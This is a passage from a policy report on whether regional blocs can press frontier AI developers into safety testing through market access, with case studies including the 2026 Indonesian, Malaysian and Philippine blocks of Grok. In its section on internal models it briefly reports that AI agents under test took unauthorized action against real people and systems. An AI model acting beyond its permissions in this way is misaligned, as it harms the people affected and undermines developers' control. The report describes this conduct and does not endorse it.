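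Shortages can end quickly, though, and developers have committed to paying for a huge amount of future capacity. The version of Anthropic's filing leaked in September included plans to spend $518 billion on computing over the next decade. Contracts covering 80% of that either rule out cancellation or require payment even for unused capacity, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). By November, the company's commitments had reached about $895 billion. If demand falls short of what these contracts assume, Anthropic will have idle computers that it must still pay for. Leaving a bloc would then save it almost nothing, so the bloc's threat would be worth nearly the full revenue from its market.

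Capacity freed by leaving ASEAN would also be harder to resell at full price, because office hours in Jakarta fall during the night in New York, when American demand is low. A developer could use it for training or for work that can wait, which Anthropic sells at a discount. Offices in São Paulo, Bogotá and Mexico City are open at about the same time as American ones and compete with them for the same computers. A shortage of computing capacity should therefore reduce the leverage of Mercosur and the Pacific Alliance more than that of ASEAN.

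### Is there a minimum market size?

Bradford gives no minimum market size for the Brussels Effect. Siegmann and Anderljung judged that Europe's 15% of the world AI market was enough, but that doesn't establish how much smaller a market could be and still be enough. If 15% were the minimum, the four blocs together would fall short, at 11% of world output.

The share of revenue a bloc must supply before a company will comply depends on the condition the bloc sets, so looking for a single percentage is probably a mistake. On the estimates above, each bloc supplies roughly 1% to 4% of OpenAI's revenue. If a condition made the model less attractive everywhere and worldwide sales fell by 2%, OpenAI would lose about $1 billion a year, as much as the middle estimate of its revenue from all of ASEAN.

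By contrast, if a local safety test and a reporting office cost a developer $40 million a year and nothing changed elsewhere, each of the four blocs would meet the threshold even on the lowest estimate, as long as the developer had spare computing capacity. If its computers were as full as Anthropic's were in the third quarter, the African Union might not meet it, since its paying market is probably the smallest.

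## What a condition can require and whether it changes the model

Each of the four blocs probably has a large enough market to get a developer to pay for a local safety test. Whether the test would make the model safer depends on what the law requires and which companies it covers. A government can most easily regulate companies on its own territory, because it can inspect and punish them. Regulating a foreign developer takes stronger legal tools, which the developer has more reason to resist.

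### Local deployers and their suppliers

A bank that uses a foreign model to decide on loans already needs a license, so its supervisor can tell it to test the model, keep records and stop using the model if it fails. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) describes how Singapore does this with guidance alone. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses banks, reviewed how some of them managed AI and published good practices. It cannot fine a bank for departing from these practices, but it can inspect banks against them and look more closely at those that fall short. Local tests also catch problems that the developer's tests miss, since a model that does well in English may still misread Thai medical notes.

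Guidance of this kind can have real force. According to Schwab and colleagues, a bank in the United Arab Emirates risks its license if it ignores the central bank's AI guidance. A Chilean expert told them that chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the national consumer agency recommended it. In both countries the authority changed how local companies behave. That is about as far as a duty on deployers can go, because a deployer cannot retrain the model and can only use it more carefully or stop using it.

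Contract terms go further because they place duties on the supplier that the deployer can enforce. Kashyap suggests that contracts should require advance notice of model changes, incident reports by a fixed deadline and cooperation with inspections, and should give the deployer a right to suspend use. If a supplier refuses to disclose what the deployer needs, the deployer has to test more, limit its use of the system or do without it. A single hospital is unlikely to get a frontier developer to change its standard contract, but a bloc could improve the odds by requiring every bank and hospital in its member states to insist on the same clauses.

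Governments can set conditions on their own purchases without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to fill in check sheets on testing, and officials verify the system before release and after a major update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government.

### A local representative

A regulator needs someone to deal with before it can punish a foreign developer directly. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, is the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia. It sorts AI systems by the harm they can do and requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a contact point in Vietnam. If a high-risk system needs a certificate before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorized representative there.

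A representative gives the regulator somewhere to send letters, but not necessarily any assets to seize. Kashyap concedes that the regulator may struggle to reach a foreign company that ignores the rules, and would then turn to the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the system. Nobody yet knows how foreign companies will respond. Two days before the law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. Vietnam kept the start date, but systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

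### Testing before release

The European Union places duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever customers later use the models for. Under the 2024 AI Act, every provider must write technical documentation, give businesses building on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* explains. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The EU threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass it.

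A Code of Practice sets out in detail how providers can meet these duties. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, its signatories must assess risks before they release a new systemic-risk model in the EU or significantly update an existing one. They identify what could go wrong, estimate its likelihood and severity, and reduce any risk they judge unacceptable. They also commit to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with the model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that a provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way. Providers do the testing themselves, and the Act does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

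The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles enforcement. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model with access to its source code, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that many of the questions most important to providers remain unsettled. The AI Office also has few staff for the job. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose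 models by 2030.

A small bloc could copy these rules more easily than it could enforce them. At OpenAI's current sales pace, a fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion, more than the middle estimate of the company's yearly revenue from any of the four blocs. OpenAI would leave rather than pay, so the largest penalty a bloc can credibly threaten is the loss of its own market. Almada also warned in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025) that many countries may lack the technical and legal staff to apply rules like the EU's to general-purpose models.

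A bloc could get around the shortage by accepting tests done for Europe. Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) proposes a standard summary for every evaluation, stating which model version the evaluators tested, how much access they had, which methods they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator elsewhere could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without repeating it. Kenya and Singapore already belong to the international network of government institutes working on common methods. Relying on such summaries would save the bloc and the developer a good deal of money, but the bloc would learn only about the hazards Europe had chosen to test for.

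### Incident reports and blocking

A duty to report incidents applies after release. Schwab and colleagues divide it into four elements: a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a penalty for not reporting. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions in their sample have both a deadline and a penalty. Two are in EU law, and the third comes from the body that governs Brazil's courts, which must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Outside the EU, no model provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

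The developer would bear this duty and could meet it cheaply, but the regulator needs a way to learn of incidents the developer does not report. Deployers could help by reporting to the same office. Schwab and colleagues also relay a suggestion by Iradukunda (2025), of the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety in the Global South. A country could record incidents using the EU Code's categories of harm and share them with the AI Office, which can investigate a provider and order changes. The country would in effect rely on Europe's power to punish, though Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda.

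If a developer breaches any of these duties, the government can block its service. The order usually goes to internet providers and app stores, which have local staff and licenses to lose, so the government can enforce it without the developer's cooperation, as some governments have done with Grok. A block cuts off local users but doesn't itself change the model. It can lead to a change only if the developer alters the model to avoid the block or have it lifted.

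### What governments have put into law

Very few of these requirements yet bind frontier developers outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union, up to July 30, 2026. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Eighty-five of them, or 22%, are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

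The 136 provisions on evaluation are the most relevant to a bloc that wants models tested, but only six are binding. Ninety let the party under evaluation carry out the evaluation itself. Most name a type of test but do not define what counts as failing it. Risk assessments often stay within the organization that wrote them, since fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

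Counting provisions measures how much governments have written, which is a poor guide to how strict they are. The framework also draws on EU, OECD and G7 documents, so it suits EU law best, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. Neither problem much weakens the finding that binding duties on developers are rare.

The table shows what they found for the seven members of the four blocs in their sample. Vietnam was not in it.

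| Country | Bloc | Areas covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Mercosur | All four | Binding rules for courts, elections and crime; general AI bill not passed |
| Singapore | ASEAN | All four | Mostly voluntary; no binding duty on developers to test |
| Kenya | African Union | All four | Nothing binding; bill in committee |
| Nigeria | African Union | Risk assessment, evaluation | Bill only |
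| South Africa | African Union | None | Government withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 |
| Chile | Pacific Alliance | Risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions | Bill only |
| Peru | Pacific Alliance | Prohibitions | Binding criminal law |

South Korea is the only country in the sample that has written its own binding duties for providers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act of 2025 requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks, and a 2026 decree sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To be covered, a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would not be covered in South Korea.

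Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about how much Korea demands. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but in their chapter on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a duty that applies to the company that built the model. Either way, at most one country outside the EU has such a duty. Korea is still relevant to the blocs because its economy is smaller than any of theirs. If frontier developers accept its rules, a market of 3% of world output is probably not too small to impose duties of this kind, although Koreans are richer than most people in the blocs and likely spend more on AI.

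Brazil could become the next test. Its general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would require providers to assess their systems and to report serious incidents by deadlines that sectoral authorities set. The Senate has passed the bill, but the Chamber of Deputies has not. In June 2026 the Chamber's president made progress conditional on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July the vote slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal*, 2026). On October 1 the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Brazil makes up most of Mercosur's market, so the bloc can hardly agree on a demanding common rule before Brazil settles its own.

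### The model or only the paperwork

Researchers disagree about whether a rule in one market changes the model that people use elsewhere or, in Bradford's terms, whether AI is divisible. Schwab and colleagues contrast an April 2026 article by Christoph with Iradukunda's work on the EU Code.

Christoph starts with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. To comply, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and running a weaker system elsewhere would then have saved them nothing. But an AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documents that come with it, giving Europeans the full risk assessment and other customers whatever their own law requires. This adds little cost because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk may eventually require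 changes to the model itself, but the EU would have to specify those rules early enough to influence how developers build it.

Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model throughout, and that customizing a model for each market would cost too much. The Code therefore becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

There is limited evidence so far on whether a condition changes the model. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by releasing Europe-only versions of their products. The article also cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. A company that mentions the Act knows about it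 but may not have changed any product.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, since Christoph's exception covers the models Iradukunda is writing about. Who is right depends largely on the duty in question.

A *documentation duty* fits Christoph's account. The developer writes a file for the regulator without changing the model. The file may still be useful abroad, because a developer that has written a thorough one for Brussels can send it to Jakarta with almost no extra work. A bloc could get this transparency with very little leverage, and its deployers would know more about what they were buying.

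Whether a *content filter* changes the model depends on where the company puts it. A filter is usually a separate program that checks what the user types or what the model answers, and the company can switch it on for accounts in one country only. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but that changes the weights, so the company must either keep a second version of the model or accept the refusals everywhere. If the law only prohibits an output, a company will normally choose the local filter because it is cheaper. To change the model, the law would have to specify what the model must be unable to do, and few laws do. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome, and none sets a level of capability at which the ban takes effect.

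A *pre-release test for dangerous capabilities* comes closest to Iradukunda's account. One such test, human uplift testing, measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it, for example in making a biological weapon. The result holds wherever people use the model, so a company that tests for Europe has in effect tested for everyone. But testing a model doesn't make it safer. The law also has to set a pass mark and a consequence for failing.

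If a model doesn't meet a bloc's condition, the developer can retrain it, which protects people everywhere. It can also add safeguards only for the bloc's users, or release the model everywhere except in the bloc. It is more likely to retrain for the EU, whose market it doesn't want to lose, than for Mercosur. In the earlier invented example, securing the cheaper condition took six states, and securing the one that changed the model worldwide took 23.

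The bloc's threat to block a service is also weakest for these dangers, because members will carry it out only if doing so spares them enough harm. A block in Southeast Asia would protect people there from a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not from an epidemic that someone started with a model's help in another region. Members therefore have little reason to accept the losses a block would cause them, and the developer knows it. Conditions on market access are better suited to harms that happen where people use the model, such as fraud, unsafe advice and sexual deepfakes. For catastrophic risks, a bloc's best chance is probably to demand tests and safeguards that Europe already requires, and to check that developers apply them to the version sold in its own market.

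### Models that market conditions cannot reach

Most of these duties become ineffective for an open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it. A developer with nothing to sell in the bloc has no reason to submit to a pre-release test there, and once people have downloaded copies, an order to withdraw the model or add a filter comes too late.

The EU gives providers of open-source models lighter duties, though stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk. A bloc with less power over developers than the EU would have to rely on the companies that offer the model to others. It could require cloud platforms and app makers within its borders to test an open-weight model before serving it to the public, keep a filter running, and report incidents. These requirements would cover most people who use a ready-made service, but not a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers.

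The bloc has even less leverage over models that a company never sells, because there is no sale to which it could attach a condition. A developer may keep such a model for its own research, or hold it back because release seems too dangerous.

A model kept internal can still do harm if it escapes the company's control or someone steals its weights. Some harm has already happened during testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorized action against real people and systems. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

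A bloc could try to reach these models indirectly by making the sale of a public chatbot depend on how the company behaves elsewhere, such as whether it reports serious incidents in internal tests. A developer could meet that condition with little effort, but a regulator in Nairobi or Brasília would have no way to tell whether the reports were complete. If developers come to use their best models mainly for their own research, the value of those models to them will also depend less on access to foreign customers.

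## What happened when governments blocked a service or threatened to

In January 2026, three ASEAN members blocked a frontier developer's chatbot because people were using it to make sexual deepfakes. This is the closest case to a test of a joint threat to block a service, although the three governments acted separately.

### The Grok blocks

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. People can use it through its own app and website or on Musk's social network X, where its public account answers posts. In December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images. Users soon began asking Grok to undress real women, and large numbers of the resulting images appeared on X. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation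 in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) cites an analysis by AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, of more than 20,000 Grok images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of those people were women, and about 2% appeared to be minors.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI formal notices on January 3 and 8 asking for technical safeguards and better moderation. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images (Wong, 2026, *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*). The MCMC rejected this because the risk came from the tool's design.

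Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on January 10. Its communications ministry used a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Malaysia followed on January 11, citing Section 233 of its Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, which prohibits obscene and grossly offensive content online. Malaysia's order applied to Grok but not the rest of X, Bernama (2026) reported.

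The Philippines announced a block on January 15. Within a day its telecommunications commission had ordered every internet provider to carry it out, according to GMA Integrated News' *CICC to lift ban on Grok following talks with developer xAI*. None of the three governments needed an AI law to act. Philippine officials cited laws against child pornography and cybercrime, according to Delumen (2026) in *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

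They restored access in the reverse order. On January 21 the Philippine cybercrime agency announced it would lift the ban because xAI had promised to disable image-manipulation features and exclude pornography altogether. The agency had not yet held the meeting meant to settle the terms, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Malaysia lifted its restriction on January 23, two days after officials met X's representatives. The MCMC said X had added safeguards but did not say what they were. The regulator had also hired lawyers to start legal proceedings, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

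Indonesia kept its block longest. It had lasted 22 days when the ministry announced on February 1 that it was restoring access conditionally, compared with 12 days in Malaysia and about five in the Philippines. The announcement came after X sent the minister a letter. The state news agency ANTARA reports that X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry said it would keep checking these measures and would block Grok again if it found violations. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had reported on January 26 that access was already back in Indonesia, but the ministry's statement describes the process as still under way on February 1.

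People could also get around the blocks. The Guardian reported that people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. A block that people can evade lets the company keep some of its users, which raises λ in the earlier inequality, and does little to stop people determined to make deepfakes.

### What made the company give way

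X and xAI made concessions in three rounds. In the first, on January 9, X limited image generation to paying users, as Fortune (2026) reported. No government had blocked Grok yet, so the blocks cannot have caused this change, although Malaysia had already sent two notices. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online-safety regulator, had also given X until that day to explain how it was protecting British users.

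On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Indonesia had blocked Grok four days earlier, and Malaysia had followed a day later. But Britain's Ofcom had also opened a formal investigation on January 12. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission had sharply criticized xAI. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that India and France were examining Grok as well. The EU, Britain and California together have about twelve times the economic output of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, so a company that cared only about revenue had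 more reason to respond to them.

In the third round, X and xAI made their promises to the three governments. They would have had little reason to do so without the blocks, but the promises partly repeated what X had already announced. Philippine officials, for example, counted the January 14 changes among the corrective measures that justified lifting their ban.

The Philippine case best isolates the effect of a block, because the government imposed its block after the January 14 announcement. X had said only that Grok's account would stop undressing people, but after the block the Philippine agency reported that xAI would remove image manipulation entirely. The Philippines, which produces less than half a percent of world output, may therefore have won a concession in five days that Britain and the EU had not. It is unclear whether xAI kept the promise, because the published tests by researchers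 and journalists don't cover the Philippine version separately.

Each block may also have made the next one easier to justify. When the Philippine authorities explained their concerns about Grok, they pointed out that Indonesia and Malaysia had already acted on the same problem.

The January 14 change was most likely a response to many governments at once, with the two existing blocks playing some part. The local promises are the only concessions that clearly resulted from the blocks.

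### Which changes were worldwide

The ban on editing applied to the Grok account on X "globally", according to the company statement quoted by Delumen. But X stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images are illegal. xAI's promise to the Philippines applied to the "local version of the platform", according to DZRH.

British law did not require X to apply its editing rule worldwide. Ofcom said in its announcement that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not oblige platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. X may have preferred a single rule because complaints were arriving from several continents, or because it wanted to limit damage to its reputation.

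Neither officials nor the company mentioned retraining the model when they described these commitments. Users could also get around the curb on X by going to Grok's own website. Both facts suggest that xAI mostly added filters and switched off features. The three governments got a change in the service, but probably not in the underlying model.

### Three blocks without an ASEAN decision

In *Grok*, a commentary for a Singaporean school of international studies, Trajano (2026) attributes the three governments' speed partly to experience. All three had already restricted online platforms over matters such as pornography and gambling, so they had the legal powers and knew how to use them. They acted one after another, without a decision by ASEAN, and the other eight members took no action against Grok.

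Trajano warns that companies will face a patchwork of rules if each government blocks or permits risky AI tools on its own, and that people will be least protected in the countries with the weakest safeguards. ASEAN already has a declaration on protecting children from online abuse. Trajano proposes that ASEAN go further and agree on what it expects of AI providers, including risk assessments, safer design of image tools and talks with regulators before a product enters the market.

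Because the governments acted separately, the company could settle with them one at a time. The Philippines accepted a promise while Malaysia and Indonesia were still blocking Grok, and Malaysia then accepted measures that it never described in public. If the three had agreed to lift their blocks only together, each could have insisted on the broad promise that the Philippines obtained, and Indonesia's demand for a written plan would have applied to all three. But acting jointly might have meant waiting. The three blocks began within a week of each other, and eleven governments would hardly have agreed on a common text that quickly.

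The threat was also unusually easy to carry out. People who lost Grok still had ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots, so a block did little damage to the three economies, and everyone could see the harm it was meant to prevent. Virginia's attorney general, who later sued over the images, argues that most major AI developers had already designed their products to refuse such requests. If so, the three governments were only asking xAI to do what most of its major rivals already did. Blocking ChatGPT because OpenAI had skipped a test for biological weapons would be a much harder decision.

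### What became of the promises

Evidence that the safeguards were failing appeared before any of the three governments restored access. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that the "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers got around the restrictions through Grok's website and its separate image tool, Grok Imagine. Two days later, the Philippine agency said it was satisfied with xAI's safeguards.

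On February 3, two days after Indonesia's announcement, Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test by nine of its reporters. Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualized images in such large numbers. But the chatbot still made them on request, even when the reporters warned it that the people shown had not consented. The concession therefore reduced the sexualized images that anyone scrolling through X would see.

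*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in June, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links WIRED had found. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were false or misleading because users could still make nonconsensual images through the standalone app and website. The company replied that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has also sued users it accuses of making such images.

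These reports show why a government needs to check for itself whether a company keeps its commitments. They concern Grok in general, so they do not prove that xAI broke its commitments to Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. Indonesia promised to keep testing Grok and threatened a second block, but none of the three governments is reported to have imposed one.

The larger regulators have been slower. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom planned to audit X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices controlled by Ofcom, but it had already concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). By October 14, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding.

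Ofcom's methods did produce one quick result when it found, while gathering evidence, that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes open pornography on X that was meant for adults only. The company fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). A bloc would need Ofcom's ability to find out whether a company's safeguards work as well as the Southeast Asian governments' ability to cut off a service within days.

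### Earlier blocks and bans

Italy's data-protection authority was the first regulator in the West to stop a leading chatbot. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, so OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The authority then listed its demands, including clearer information for users, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and age checks. OpenAI met enough of these demands to reopen the service on April 28. Some of the changes were specific to Italy, but OpenAI offered the objection form across the EU.

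Italy was in a stronger position than a country of its size would normally be, because it was applying a law that 26 other countries shared and other European data-protection authorities were beginning to coordinate their own inquiries. By satisfying the Italian authority, OpenAI also reduced its risk in the rest of the EU. The Italian authority had less success with DeepSeek, which it blocked in January 2025 after the Chinese developer replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not return within weeks with a plan to comply.

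Brazil has twice won concessions on its own. In July 2024 its data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from the country two weeks later. At the end of August the authority let training resume after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to opt out and leave out data from people under 18.

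The second dispute was much harsher. X had refused a Supreme Court judge's order to suspend certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office, which left it without the local representative that Brazilian law requires. The judge ordered internet providers to block X from August 30, 2024, and set fines for people who used a VPN to reach it. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk controls. More than two million people, most of them Brazilians, joined the rival network Bluesky within about a week. The judge restored access on October 8, after X had appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid about $5 million in fines.

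The Brazilian court could put pressure on Musk's business even while X had no office in the country, because Starlink had money and customers there. Few members of the four blocs would have this advantage against a frontier developer.

Indonesia had also used its market for leverage before the Grok block. In October 2024 it blocked sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met its commitments under local content rules. The government rejected Apple's offer to invest $100 million and kept the ban until February 2025, when Apple agreed to invest more than $300 million. Sales began in April. Acting alone, a country with about 1.3% of world output got Apple to more than triple its offer by waiting. But the investments might bring Apple some return, and the government did not ask it to change the phone.

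### Companies that held their products back

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires the largest platforms to pay news publishers for carrying their work. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and had not restored it two years later. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

Canadian officials had estimated that the law would cost Meta about C$62 million a year, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue of more than US$100 billion. Meta argued that news was worth little to it because news made up less than 3% of what users saw in their feeds. It probably also feared that other governments would demand the same payment, a cost that counts toward *P* in the earlier inequality.

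Meta also didn't have to leave Canada. It gave up only the part of its service that the law covered and kept selling advertisements there. AI developers could respond to a bloc similarly, for instance by withholding their newest model while still selling an older one. The bloc could try to prevent this by barring all of a developer's products unless the developer met its condition, but its users would then lose more if the developer refused.

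Companies have held back AI products even from the EU. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data-protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. Meta released the assistant there nine months later with fewer features than in the United States. Apple said the same month that it would delay Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

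Both companies came back, as expected for a market of that size. A smaller bloc should expect longer delays, and its members may find it hard to tell whether a company is still adapting its product or has given up on the market.

### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out DeepSeek because Italy's dispute with it produced no comparable settlement.

| Market | Demand | Cost to the company | Duration | Result |
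|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, 2026 (Grok) | Prevent sexual deepfakes | Probably low: filters and lost image features | 22, 12 and about 5 days | Promises to all three; tests elsewhere found the safeguards still failing |
| Italy, 2023 (ChatGPT) | Privacy information, a right to object, age checks | Low | About 4 weeks | OpenAI complied |
| Brazil, 2024 (Meta) | Stop training AI on users' posts | Delay and lost data | About 2 months | Training resumed with an easier opt-out |
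| Brazil, 2024 (X) | Block accounts, appoint a representative, pay fines | About $5 million, plus lost users | 39 days | X complied |
| Indonesia, 2024 (iPhone 16) | Local investment | More than $300 million | About 4 months to a deal | Apple agreed to invest |
| Canada, 2023 (Meta) | Pay news publishers | Estimated C$62 million a year, plus the precedent | More than 2 years | Meta withdrew news |
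| Canada, 2023 (Google) | Pay news publishers | C$100 million a year | No withdrawal | Google paid |
| EU, 2024–25 (Meta and Apple) | Follow data-protection and competition rules | Unknown | Roughly 5 to 9 months' delay | Both released their AI products later |

Companies mostly gave way when the demand was specific and complying cost little compared with the business they wanted to keep. The main exception is Meta's refusal in Canada, where it could drop the regulated part of its service without losing much.

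Brazil and Indonesia won their earlier disputes without help from their neighbors, so pooling would matter mainly for smaller members and for demands that cost companies more to meet.

The sample also includes only disputes that became public. A government that expects a company to walk away may never make the threat, so the table probably overstates how effective threats are. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because a company may accept a condition in private talks before the government needs to threaten it.

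None of these governments required a developer to let outsiders test a model's safety before release, to hold the model back if it failed, or to retrain it. Brazil's order to Meta came closest, because it interfered with training, but Meta eventually used most of the data anyway. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond if a bloc asked it to delay its most profitable model.

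## What trade blocs have won and lost by bargaining together

Governments have bargained through regional blocs for more than half a century, mostly over tariffs and foreign investment. Their record is the best available evidence on whether a group of small economies stays together when the other side offers its members separate deals.

### Why small states join a group

A very small state deals with many of the same foreign governments and international organizations as a large one, but it has few negotiators and little to offer or withhold. Andriamananjara and Schiff (1998), in *Regional groupings among microstates*, model a group that such states form to share the cost of negotiating and to gain more bargaining power than any of them has alone. The model leaves out the usual gains from regional free trade, which may be tiny or negative for states of this size.

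Schiff (2010), in *Small State Regional Cooperation, South-South and South-North Migration, and International Trade*, develops the model further. In simplified notation, each member's net benefit from negotiating an issue in a group of *n* states is

*B*(*n*) = *R*(*n*) − *E*(*n*) − *A*(*n*)

where

- *R* is what each member gets out of the negotiation, which rises with the size of the group, though each new member adds less than the one before;
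- *E* is each member's share of the cost of dealing with outsiders, which falls as more states divide it;
- *A* is each member's cost of agreeing on a common position, which rises faster and faster as the group grows and is higher if the members' economies are less alike.

States form a group only if it gives them more than they could get alone. They are more likely to form one if they have many issues to negotiate, because the same staff and meetings can cover every issue.

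The table illustrates this with invented figures, in millions of dollars per issue. *R* is 10√*n*, *E* is 8/*n* and *A* is 0.1(*n* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. In the last column, agreeing costs three times as much.

| States in the group | Net benefit to each if they are similar | Net benefit to each if they differ more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 22.7 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 18.6 | −20.6 |

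With these figures, similar states do best in a group of ten and dissimilar ones in a group of five. Fifteen dissimilar states would do better negotiating alone than together. The African Union has 55 members with very different economies, so a smaller group within it might bargain better than the whole.

*Regional Cooperation among Microstates* (Andriamananjara and Schiff, 2001) also compares entry rules, which affect the size of the group. If members control entry but charge no fee, they will stop admitting states at the size that gives each member the most. If they can charge an entry fee, they will admit more states, up to the number that is best for the region as a whole. If anyone may join, the group keeps growing until its members are no better off than outsiders.

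The main example is the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), whose fifteen members include twelve with fewer than a million people. CARICOM has done little for trade among its members, but they have pooled their negotiators and taken common positions in talks with larger countries. They have also traded votes to get their own candidates elected to posts such as Commonwealth Secretary-General. This is good evidence that pooling helps small states get a hearing, but weaker evidence that it gets them better terms from outsiders.

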